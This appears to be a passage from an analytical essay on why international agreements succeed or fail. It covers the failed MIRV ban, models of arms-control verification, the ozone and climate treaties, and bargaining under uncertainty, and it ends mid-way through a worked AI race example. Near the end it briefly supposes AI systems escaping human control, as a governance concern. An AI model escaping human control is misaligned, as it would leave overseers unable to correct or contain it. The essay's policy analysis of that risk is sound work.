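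Nixon took office in January 1969 but did not open exploratory talks with the Soviet Union until November. The United States had flown seven tests of multiple-warhead missiles by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the next year. Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, urged Nixon to propose that both countries stop where they were. His agency predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its SS-9 missiles by 1978. With 400 such missiles, it could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at America's land-based force of about a thousand missiles.

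Senator Edward Brooke asked for a moratorium on MIRV tests in April 1969. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, advised against it because it would limit the president's options. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Smith's proposal interested some of Kissinger's staff, but Nixon forbade Smith to present it to the Soviet Union. The Senate later voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

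In April 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a MIRV ban that suited its own position. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment but not production, so the United States could have stockpiled a weapon it had nearly finished testing. It also required inspections on Soviet territory, which Kieninger says Kissinger added to ensure that Moscow would refuse. The Soviet Union, which had not begun testing, proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed tests and required no inspectors. Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*, quotes Smith's later remark that a cynic might suspect the two governments of secretly cooperating to avoid a ban.

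The United States had completed its tests by the summer of 1970. Potter dates the first deployment to the middle of that year, though Kieninger puts it in 1971 or 1972. The Soviet Union was no longer interested in a ban on flight tests, because it would have left only the United States with a proven weapon.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known as SALT I. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two interceptor sites. An interim agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based and 740 submarine-launched missiles, and the United States 1,054 and 656. It did not limit warheads, and the United States would have about 5,900 and the Soviet Union 3,700. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers often pursue disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation, with the ABM Treaty as its main example. Kissinger told senators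 at the time that the interim agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States was ahead.

In May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, not to test MIRVs on land-based missiles, while the United States would keep the MIRVs it already had. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger later admitted in private that the proposal's cynicism embarrassed him. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. In November 1974 the two sides provisionally agreed that each could have 1,320 missiles with MIRVs.

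Kissinger recognised the danger of MIRVs but gave more weight to their advantage, since the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year and MIRVs were the American answer. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), also by Krepon, cites a memorandum of July 1970 in which Kissinger warned Nixon that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. Although he had given this warning, Kissinger said at a press briefing on 3 December 1974 that he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when the decisions were made five years earlier.

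### Had the chance passed?

Many people on both sides of the debate over multiple-warhead missiles believed that a verifiable ban had been possible until about 1970 and impossible afterwards. Potter called this a myth and proposed a ban on flight tests of the land-based missiles, even though the United States and the Soviet Union had already deployed them. Armed forces keep testing missiles for as long as they rely on them. By October 1975 the US Air Force had launched 38 Minuteman III missiles in one test programme, and it planned seven more launches a year. Potter argued that without tests, commanders would lose confidence in the missiles and press for replacements with single warheads. Other countries could monitor this ban as easily as one signed in 1969.

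Potter's proposal would have worked more slowly and less reliably than an early ban. He admitted that nobody could say how fast confidence would decline. An ageing missile might become too inaccurate to hit a silo but could still destroy a city, so a government that wanted only to deter an attack might have kept its MIRVs. Potter thought the main obstacle was resistance from the armed forces and officials who depended on the weapon. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles, with inspections, but it never came into force.

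Krepon argues in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that concerns about verification were "hardly decisive" even in 1969 and 1970, and that hard-liners in both capitals wanted freedom of action. He cites a committee of outside advisers under John McCloy, which told Nixon that the United States could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors on Soviet soil. William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, thought the refusal to ban MIRVs was the key decision of SALT I, but he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced both a ban and tight limits on ABMs through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union. The case for a missed chance is weakest on whether Moscow would have agreed to stop, which Kieninger accepts nobody knows.

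A ban could therefore still be verified after the political opportunity for one had passed. In the spring of 1969, a ban would have required the United States to give up an unfinished weapon. By late 1970, a test ban would have locked in the American lead, so the Soviet Union had the same reason to refuse as it had under the Baruch Plan. By 1977, both countries had large forces and powerful organisations to protect. The opportunity passed because both governments had more and more to lose, and opponents of a ban could cite verification as a respectable reason to reject it.

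### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that arming is expensive, so two rivals should both gain from a deal that preserves the balance between them at lower cost. Rivals seldom make such deals, and fear of cheating alone cannot explain why, because a country can open its territory to inspectors to show that it is complying. But inspections can also reveal targets to a rival, as they would have in the Soviet Union in 1946.

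Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Let s be the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the watcher can respond, and d the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The effort costs k, and success is worth G more to the cheat than being caught. S is the total saving from the deal, which the watcher can use to reward compliance. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, the state will refrain from cheating only if

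S × (s + d(1 − s)) ≥ s × G − k

The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. With S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, the required chance of detection rises steeply as the weapon nears completion.

| Chance that a secret effort succeeds before a response (s) | Chance of detection needed (d) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 38% |
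| 30% | 71% |
| 40% | Even certain detection is not enough |

Acting early therefore makes verification easier even if the instruments do not improve. Coe and Vaynman divide time into short periods, so they assume that s is small. The last row goes beyond their argument, but it fairly represents a weapon that is ready to deploy, as MIRVs were in 1970.

If the watcher's own intelligence can catch cheating reliably enough, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise they need inspections, but these must not reveal so much that the watcher would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. No agreement is possible if every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals too much. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was cheating, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. An appendix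 by Coe and Vaynman shows that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

They find this trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for a general limit on arms because it feared exposing its weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had no forbidden weapons left, because it expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to overthrow its government.

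This theory does not easily explain MIRVs. A ban on flight tests needed no inspectors, so it could not have revealed too much, but the two governments did not agree to one. Coe and Vaynman reply to arguments of this kind that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it through a bargain, at lower cost. Their reply is sound if the rival will concede superiority. Moscow would not, and Nixon thought he could get it by building more weapons.

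A related theory explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly every military technology has civilian uses, and the harder it is to tell the military and civilian versions apart, the more closely inspectors must look. They will also see more secrets if the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely. Political scientists proposed the theory and applied it to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

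| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles after 1970, satellites until 1970: the best prospects | Warships, aircraft: deals with few or no inspections |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear fuel: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970, biotechnology after 1953: almost no deals |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement that covers a technology in the bottom right cell, and it has no effective verification. The pattern is striking, but the same researchers built the theory and classified the cases. Governments may also have had other reasons to reject agreements on some of these technologies.

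Satellites are the clearest example of a chance for an arms control agreement that was lost as a technology spread. When governments signed the Outer Space Treaty, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually identify their purpose. By the late 1970s, armies relied on them for surveillance and navigation, commercial services had appeared, and spacecraft that could dock with satellites to repair them could also sabotage them. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much.

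An agreement on long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier with time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them but could not tell Soviet missiles from the rockets that launched spacecraft, so it asked for inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads, so SALT I did not need inspectors.

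The two theories therefore support early action for different reasons and under different conditions. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, delay is dangerous because a rival may get closer to a decisive weapon, or because the sites inspectors must visit may fill with other secrets. In the dual-use theory, speed matters most when a technology is about to spread through the armed forces and the economy. Waiting may help if military and civilian versions are likely to become easier to tell apart.

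The political scientists who proposed the dual-use theory expect controls on military AI to fail on both counts. An early agreement could avoid only the problem of widespread use. Inspectors would see fewer secrets, but they would still need to look inside a system to learn its purpose. The researchers suggest that governments limit how countries use such technologies instead of what they possess, since harmful actions are easier to observe. They acknowledge that a government could then respond only after the damage was done.

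## Ozone and climate agreements, 1974 to 2015

A government that sees the danger of a weapon may still fear that a rival will exploit its restraint, but atmospheric pollution raises this fear much less. In 1974 two chemists warned that common industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1979 a panel of the American National Academy of Sciences warned that carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas would heat the planet. Both pollutants last for a very long time and harm countries that did little to emit them. Governments signed a treaty thirteen years after each warning. The 1987 ozone treaty required cuts in the chemicals, and governments have since eliminated nearly all of them. The 1992 climate treaty set no binding limits, and carbon dioxide emissions have since grown by about two thirds.

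### The ozone treaties

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet sunlight that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and above all spray cans. Before anyone had observed ozone loss, Molina and Rowland proposed in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (June 1974) that CFCs drift upwards intact until sunlight breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone.

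Americans soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer, without waiting for proof, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in non-essential sprays. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands passed bans too. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) suggests that people acted because skin cancer is easy to picture and a spray can is easy to give up. Most European governments refused to follow. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers.

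American concern then faded. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 7% if CFC production continued at its 1977 level, and the subject dropped out of public view, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*. That year, members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols in 1978 if they had known then what they knew now. In 1983 the United States changed its mind again and asked other countries to adopt its aerosol ban. This would have cost the United States almost nothing, since it already had the ban, but the Europeans still refused.

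Governments decided in 1981 to draft a convention, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. The resulting Vienna Convention of March 1985 provided for research and the exchange of information but set no limits. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), the United States and its allies introduced a separate, last-minute resolution that reopened negotiations and set 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Journalists soon called this the ozone hole.

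Formal talks opened in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which took effect on 1 January 1989. It required industrialised countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% by 1994 and by half by 1999. The Americans had proposed a 95% cut and the Europeans had proposed a freeze.

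In London in June 1990 the members agreed to stop using CFCs altogether by 2000. By 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the controlled chemicals, and every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). The ozone layer should recover later this century, although Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) warn of unexpected new emissions in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*.

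### How much the ozone hole mattered

Governments had set 1987 as their target for a protocol two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. This timing counts against the simplest version of the account, given by IISD and many others, that the discovery prompted the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks. Their models had not predicted it, and it might have had natural causes. Daniel Albritton writes in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that nobody gave the hole as a reason for the protocol, since scientists had not agreed on what caused it.

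The negotiators relied on forecasts. World production of CFCs had levelled off after 1974 but was growing again by several per cent a year. At 3% annual growth, the models predicted a loss of about 10% of the world's ozone within 75 years. A freeze would limit the average loss to about 2% at most, but the loss at 60 degrees north would still reach 7%, so the forecasts supported cutting production rather than just freezing it. CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for roughly a century, so a modest early cut would do more good than a drastic late one. Researchers have since used formal models and experiments on climate bargaining to examine whether this kind of uncertainty helps or hinders agreement.

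But the ozone hole could have influenced ministers without appearing in the official case for the treaty. Satellite maps of it had reached newspapers and Senate hearings by the end of 1985. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, confidently told the press that CFCs were to blame, though Andersen and colleagues point out that this went beyond his evidence. After the discovery, DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, publicly supported a freeze on emissions. Benedick and Albritton also had some reason to play down the hole, because both admired the protocol as a case of governments acting before anyone could prove damage.

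The ozone hole probably made failure in Montreal more embarrassing, though it did not start the negotiations. Its effect on the later tightening of the protocol is much clearer. Two weeks after the signing, an expedition announced high levels of chlorine over Antarctica and the worst seasonal ozone loss on record. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were responsible and that ozone had also thinned slightly over Europe, North America and much of Asia. The models behind the protocol had not predicted the hole or the full extent of the thinning elsewhere, and governments moved to phase out CFCs completely.

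Scientists could easily have missed this warning. Chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from 0.6 parts per billion to over 2, before ozone began to fall. Japanese researchers published low readings in 1984 without recognising their significance. American and Japanese satellites had also passed over the hole, but their operators had programmed the computers to reject measurements so far below the models' predictions.

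### The climate treaties

Sunstein traces the scientific study of climate change to an 1896 paper. A 1979 panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The foreword to its report warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

Few political leaders took much interest in climate change until 1988. That June, during a heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% sure that the warming already under way was not natural variation. Later that year governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science. Benedick had recommended such a body in 1987, modelled on the ozone assessments. In December the UN General Assembly called climate change a "common concern of mankind", and heads of state discussed it at meetings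 in The Hague and Paris in 1989, as Resources' *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change* records.

In the climate negotiations, Europe favoured binding limits on emissions and the United States resisted them, the reverse of their positions on ozone. As a result, the Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, set no binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012.

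Many countries had to do little to meet their targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 level of emissions, but the collapse of its economy had already cut them to 30% below that level. Germany promised a cut of 8%, but the closure of East German industry had already cut its emissions by 10%. The United States accepted a cut of 7%, which would have been expensive. Five months before the protocol was adopted, however, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that set no limits for developing countries. No president submitted the protocol for ratification, and it took effect without the United States in February 2005.

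The Paris Agreement of December 2015 covers nearly every country, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

| Year | Event | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement (approximate, billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 20 |
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony, founding of the IPCC | 22 |
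| 1992 | Framework Convention | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto signed | 24 |
| 2005 | Kyoto in force | 30 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35 |
| 2025 | Ten years after Paris | 38 |

Emissions might have grown faster without these agreements. Over a similar period, by contrast, emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals fell by more than 95%.

### How long agreement took

The table shows the number of years to an agreement without binding limits (Vienna for ozone, Rio for climate) and to one with binding limits (Montreal for ozone, Kyoto for climate). In the table, political recognition begins with the 1981 decision to draft a convention for ozone, and with the General Assembly's December 1988 resolution for climate.

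| Counted from | Agreement without limits | Binding limits signed | Binding limits in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone: scientific warning, June 1974 | 10.7 years | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| Ozone: political recognition, 1981 | about 4 | about 6 | about 7.5 |
| Ozone: report of the hole, May 1985 | two months before the report | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Climate: scientific warning, July 1979 | 12.9 years | 18.4 | 25.6 |
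| Climate: political recognition, December 1988 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Climate: Hansen's testimony, June 1988 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 16.7 |

The Paris Agreement came 36 years after the Charney report and 27 years after Hansen's testimony.

These figures depend on the starting date. For example, the lag before the Montreal Protocol is nine and a half years if counted from the American aerosol ban of 1978. The time from political recognition to a first treaty was still about the same for ozone and climate. The two cases diverged when governments had to accept limits that required sacrifices.

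The European Community was the last party whose consent the ozone treaty needed, and in 1987 it was still asking for only a freeze. Once it gave way, the treaty followed within months, because the Vienna Convention, the scientific assessments and much of the text were already in place. Persuading governments, rather than drafting, therefore took up most of the thirteen years from 1974 to 1987.

In both cases, governments accepted international limits only after they took the problem seriously, but recognising it was not enough. The ozone talks made little progress while American interest lapsed in the early 1980s. The United States had recognised the danger to the ozone layer by 1978, nine years before there was a treaty, and governments that had recognised climate change by 1992 let emissions keep rising.

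### Why similar warnings led to different results

Sunstein argues that the United States treated the Montreal and Kyoto protocols differently because its government expected to gain from Montreal and lose from Kyoto. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought benefits of $1,373 billion, about $65 for every dollar spent, so the United States had no reason to free-ride. It still had reason to recruit other countries, because the EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by half by 2100 without controls, by 49% if only the United States acted, and by about 1% under the treaty.

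The EPA may have wanted to make the agreement look good, but President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. The council's study helped settle a dispute within the administration, where some opponents of controls had suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead.

An influential estimate put the most likely American cost of the Kyoto Protocol at $325 billion, with a range of $91 billion to $852 billion depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Prominent analyses found that the United States would lose on balance even if every party complied. Daniel Magraw (2008) replied to Sunstein that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully apply to climate change. Magraw may be right about the method, but Sunstein is explaining what American politicians believed, and a flawed estimate can still influence how they vote.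 Sunstein's account is weaker on another point, because industry helped to form those beliefs. Sunstein himself calls one industry-funded forecast of 2.4 million lost jobs wildly inflated.

Expected cost also helps to explain why the Senate objected to exemptions for developing countries in 1997 but had accepted a ten-year delay for them under the Montreal Protocol. The exemptions went further than the delay, since developing countries eventually had to cut CFCs under the Montreal Protocol but faced no limits under Kyoto. Still, the Senate ratified the Montreal Protocol unanimously even though no developing country had accepted the same timetable as the United States.

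CFCs were also a much smaller business. A few large chemical companies dominated production, nearly all of it in industrialised countries, whereas cutting greenhouse gases affects virtually every part of the economy (The Foreign Service Journal, 2010). Katzke and Futerman draw a similar contrast between superintelligence and AI in general. The comparison should not be taken much further, and according to one argument made in 2013, climate is a poor guide to AI.

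American companies had made progress on substitutes for CFCs before the treaty, because the 1978 ban had pushed them to look for alternatives. Dialogue Earth argues that this progress made it easier to set policy. In September 1986 a coalition of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls. The following year a team of experts from five countries estimated that the new chemicals would cost only three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for less than $2 a kilogram. Benedick stresses that the best available technology still could not meet the treaty's targets. The treaty guaranteed that the market for CFCs would shrink, which made it profitable to finish developing the substitutes.

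Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the Montreal Protocol included trade restrictions against countries that did not join. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated them for the United States, describes them in an oral history from ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. Members would ban trade in CFCs with non-members, restrict some products containing CFCs, and study whether to restrict goods made using them, such as electronics. Without these restrictions, a Korean company outside the treaty could have undercut its American rivals, because refrigerators with the replacement chemicals cost more. Reinstein says members never had to use the restrictions, because every country eventually joined.

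Andersen and colleagues credit much of the success on ozone to a policy they call "start and strengthen". The Montreal Protocol initially covered eight chemicals and provided for regular scientific and technical reviews. It now covers more than ninety. Climate negotiators copied much of this design, with a framework first, a protocol later and a standing scientific panel, so the design alone cannot explain the success on ozone.

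The early ozone limits worked because they changed what companies wanted. ICI had encouraged British resistance for years, but by 1990 it saw a market for substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a timetable to eliminate CFCs. Once the ozone treaty had set its first modest limits, producers had less to lose each year by giving up CFCs. This differed from the contests over the hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads, where each year of delay gave governments more to lose by stopping.

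## Models of agreeing before or after the facts are known

American officials expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol and to lose from the Kyoto Protocol, and the United States joined only the Montreal Protocol. If nobody had been able to estimate the gains and losses, the country might have accepted both treaties or neither. Since the 1990s, economists have used mathematical models, and later laboratory experiments, to study how such knowledge affects treaty-making. Their results matter for AI because governments do not yet know who will lead or how dangerous the technology will be, but will learn more about both as systems improve.

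Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, describe two opposing views. Oran Young argued in 1994 that governments find it easier to agree before they know exactly who will win and lose, because their positions harden once they know. Richard Cooper argued in 1989 that countries will act together only after they have resolved most of the uncertainty.

Young was relying on the veil of uncertainty, a term from a 1985 book by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Parties behind the veil do not know whether they will be winners or losers, so a fair rule can appeal to all of them. Two farmers can easily agree that whichever of them suffers less in the next drought will help the other, as long as neither knows who that will be. Once the drought has ruined one farm, the luckier farmer has no selfish reason to make the promise.

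### How the models work

Most of the models have two stages. Each country first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Nobody can force a country to join, so a treaty lasts only if it is what economists call stable, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

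In these models, governments decide whether to join an agreement and then how much to cut emissions. The models differ in when governments learn the facts. With no learning, they make both decisions without knowing the facts. With partial learning, they learn the facts after deciding whether to join but before choosing their cuts. With full learning, they learn the facts before making either decision. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) compares partial learning to the Kyoto Protocol, because scientists published several updated assessments between its signature in 1997 and the years in which countries had to meet their targets.

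### Learning who gains

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries form coalitions more easily when they are similar, and that they are more similar before they learn the facts than afterwards. In their model, three countries know the total benefit of cutting pollution but not how it will be divided among them. All three join if they negotiate before learning the division, but at most two join if they negotiate afterwards.

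A numerical example with the payoffs from Finus and Pintassilgo's version of the model shows why. Three countries gain 1, 2 and 3 from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, and a country that cuts x units pays x²/2. At first, each country knows only that it is equally likely to have any of these three gains, so it expects to gain 2 per unit. If all three join, each cuts 6 units and expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. A country that left would also expect 18, because the money it saved by cutting less would equal its loss from the smaller total cut. The models assume that an indifferent country joins, so the treaty is stable.

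Now suppose the countries learn their true gains before they decide.

| Gain per unit cut | Payoff with no treaty | Payoff if all three join | Payoff from leaving while the other two cooperate | Payoff if all join and make side payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 36 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Total | 29 | 54 | | 54 |

The country that gains least would have to cut as much as the others, so it would do better without a treaty. No pair of countries can sustain a treaty either. The total payoff falls from 54 to 29, although the true costs and benefits are the same. With partial learning, the countries would already have joined and would still get 54.

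Side payments solve the problem in this example. The three countries could get 10.5, 18 and 22.5 by leaving, or 51 in total, which is less than the 54 they get in total by staying. The country that gains most can therefore pay the others enough to keep them in and still be better off than if it left.

Larger groups do much worse, even when they negotiate before the facts are known. Finus and Pintassilgo find that without learning, the stable treaty has three members however many countries there are. With full learning and no side payments, it has two members if there are four or more countries. Ignorance therefore helps, but most of the world still stays out of the treaty. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, also extends Na and Shin's model to more countries and finds that the timing of the talks makes no significant difference.

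If countries can make side payments, knowledge can become an advantage. Without a treaty, a country that gains a lot from cleaner air makes large, expensive emission cuts, while its neighbours leave cheap ones undone. Treaty members can share out the cuts more efficiently, a saving that outsiders do not get. The more the countries differ, the larger the saving. When only the division of benefits is uncertain, full learning with side payments gives the highest total payoff if there are at least ten countries, but ignorance is still better for four to nine.

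Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* also examines what happens when countries do not know which of them will find emissions cuts most expensive. If countries can make side payments, learning this always produces a better outcome than not knowing, because members of the agreement can make the cuts where they cost least.

### Learning how bad the danger is

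The danger may also be the same for everybody but of unknown size. Charles Kolstad studied this case in 2007, and Kolstad and Ulph extended the analysis in 2008. In their models, countries can choose whether to pollute, but not how much.

Suppose there are twenty countries, and polluting is worth 1 to the country that does it. Each polluter harms every country by either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal odds, so governments that don't know which expect 0.3. Members of a treaty stop polluting only if the harm one of them would do to all the members together is at least 1. That takes ten members if the harm to each is 0.1, four if it is 0.3, and two if it is 0.5. The treaty never grows beyond this minimum, because if it had an extra member, any member could leave knowing the others would still have reason not to pollute.

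| When governments learn the harm | Members | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | −80 |
| After joining | 2 | −91 |
| Before joining | 10 if the harm is low, 2 if it is high | −86 |

The total would be 0 if nobody polluted and −100 if everybody did. Learning the harm before joining raises the average number of members from four to six, but the result is still worse than under ignorance, because the treaty is smallest when pollution does the most damage. Learning after joining is usually worse still in this model, though it also allows a second, larger treaty if the harm is very likely to be low. In a later paper, *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements*, Kolstad and Ulph (2011) found that ignorance again gave the highest total payoff in most cases.

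A government acting alone can always ignore a fact, so more information should never hurt it. It can hurt here because other governments also respond to the information. Each considers whether its membership is still essential, and when the danger is great, a small group is enough to keep the treaty going.

This result depends heavily on the rule that countries either pollute fully or not at all. Finus and Pintassilgo let countries choose how much to cut. When only the size of the harm is uncertain, their treaty has three members whether or not governments learn. Learning still raises the total payoff, because countries cut more when the harm turns out to be high and make fewer unnecessary cuts when it is low.

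They also consider uncertainty about both the size of the benefits and how they are divided, which is probably closest to real climate talks. Without side payments, full learning gives the worst outcome if there are fewer than 29 countries and the best if there are 32 or more. With side payments, it gives the best outcome if there are five or more. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, used a climate model with large differences between regions and payments among them, and reached much more favourable conclusions about learning than the simpler models did. Kolstad and Ulph's result also reverses in most cases if governments are strongly averse to risk, since they may then prefer to learn the facts before committing.

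Another weakness of the veil of uncertainty is that it helps an agreement only if the people behind it expect to gain. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that people may reject a trade reform that would benefit the country as a whole if they cannot tell in advance who will gain. Suppose 40 voters out of 100 know that they will gain 1. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which. Each of these 60 expects to lose on average and votes no, so the reform fails, even though 60 of the 100 voters would have gained from it.

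Together, the models support Young only in part. Learning who will win makes agreement harder when the parties can't compensate one another, but learning how serious a common danger is usually helps, unless countries have only an all-or-nothing choice. Earlier agreement is therefore not always easier. Compensation is harder to arrange for weapons than for pollution, because money or technology given to a rival may also strengthen its armed forces.

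### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

The treaty models mostly treat harm as gradual. Countries' incentives change if there is a threshold beyond which everyone suffers a catastrophe. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if countries know where the threshold is and have a great deal to gain by avoiding it, they will keep to an agreement without the threat of punishment, because any country that left would bring on the catastrophe.

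In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with volunteers in groups of ten. Each player had some money and could spend part of it on imaginary cuts in emissions. If the group spent too little to avoid crossing the threshold, every player lost a large sum. Some groups knew exactly where the threshold was, while others knew only the range it fell in.

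*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews such experiments and reports that groups could coordinate well enough to avoid the catastrophe when players knew the threshold. When they did not know it, cooperation collapsed and a catastrophe was all but guaranteed. Uncertainty about how much players would lose did much less harm than uncertainty about where the threshold was.

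Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose ten players must pay 100 between them or lose 20 each. If the others each pay 10, a player who drops out saves 10 but loses 20, so nobody drops out. The players are in a trust dilemma. Now suppose the total needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Within that range, each extra unit a player pays cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 0.2 to the player and 2 to the whole group but costs the player 1. Each player now does better by holding back, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though together they could still prevent the catastrophe.

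Players do not need perfect knowledge, because full payment in this example is stable as long as the range is narrower than 20. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line of this kind and ran another experiment to look for it. Groups succeeded when the uncertainty was below the line and failed when it was above. Research that narrows the range a little may therefore rescue an agreement if it moves the range across the line, but may otherwise achieve nothing.

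An uncertain threshold still produced more cooperation than no threshold. In related experiments, players did particularly badly when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that ignorance helps. The players were much alike and learned the location of a danger they all shared, so the knowledge gave no one a reason to leave. Volunteers playing for small sums are a weak guide to how governments behave, though the results match the theory. For AI, the experiments suggest that a general warning about catastrophe may not be enough. Governments that agree AI could escape human control, but don't know which systems could do so, are in the same position as the players who failed.

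### A worked example of the window

The following constructed example applies these results to a race between two countries. All the numbers are invented. In a race, the leader gains 6 and the other country loses 10, whereas under an agreement both get 0. A country that leads with probability p can expect 6p − 10(1 − p) from the race, so avoiding the race is worth 10 − 16p to it. The country also thinks, with probability q, that the technology matters at all. If agreeing costs it 0.5, it signs only if

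q(10 − 16p) > 0.5

If both countries have an even chance of leading, each signs only if q is above 0.25. Below that, both would benefit from an agreement if the technology turned out to matter, but neither thinks that likely enough to justify the trouble. If both are certain that it matters, a country signs only if its chance of leading is below about 59%. The countries therefore reach an agreement only if they take the technology seriously while the race is still close.

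Now let the leader lose 4 in a race instead of gaining 6, perhaps because it cannot control what it has built. Avoiding the race is then worth 10 − 6p, and a country signs if

q(10 − 6p) > 0.5

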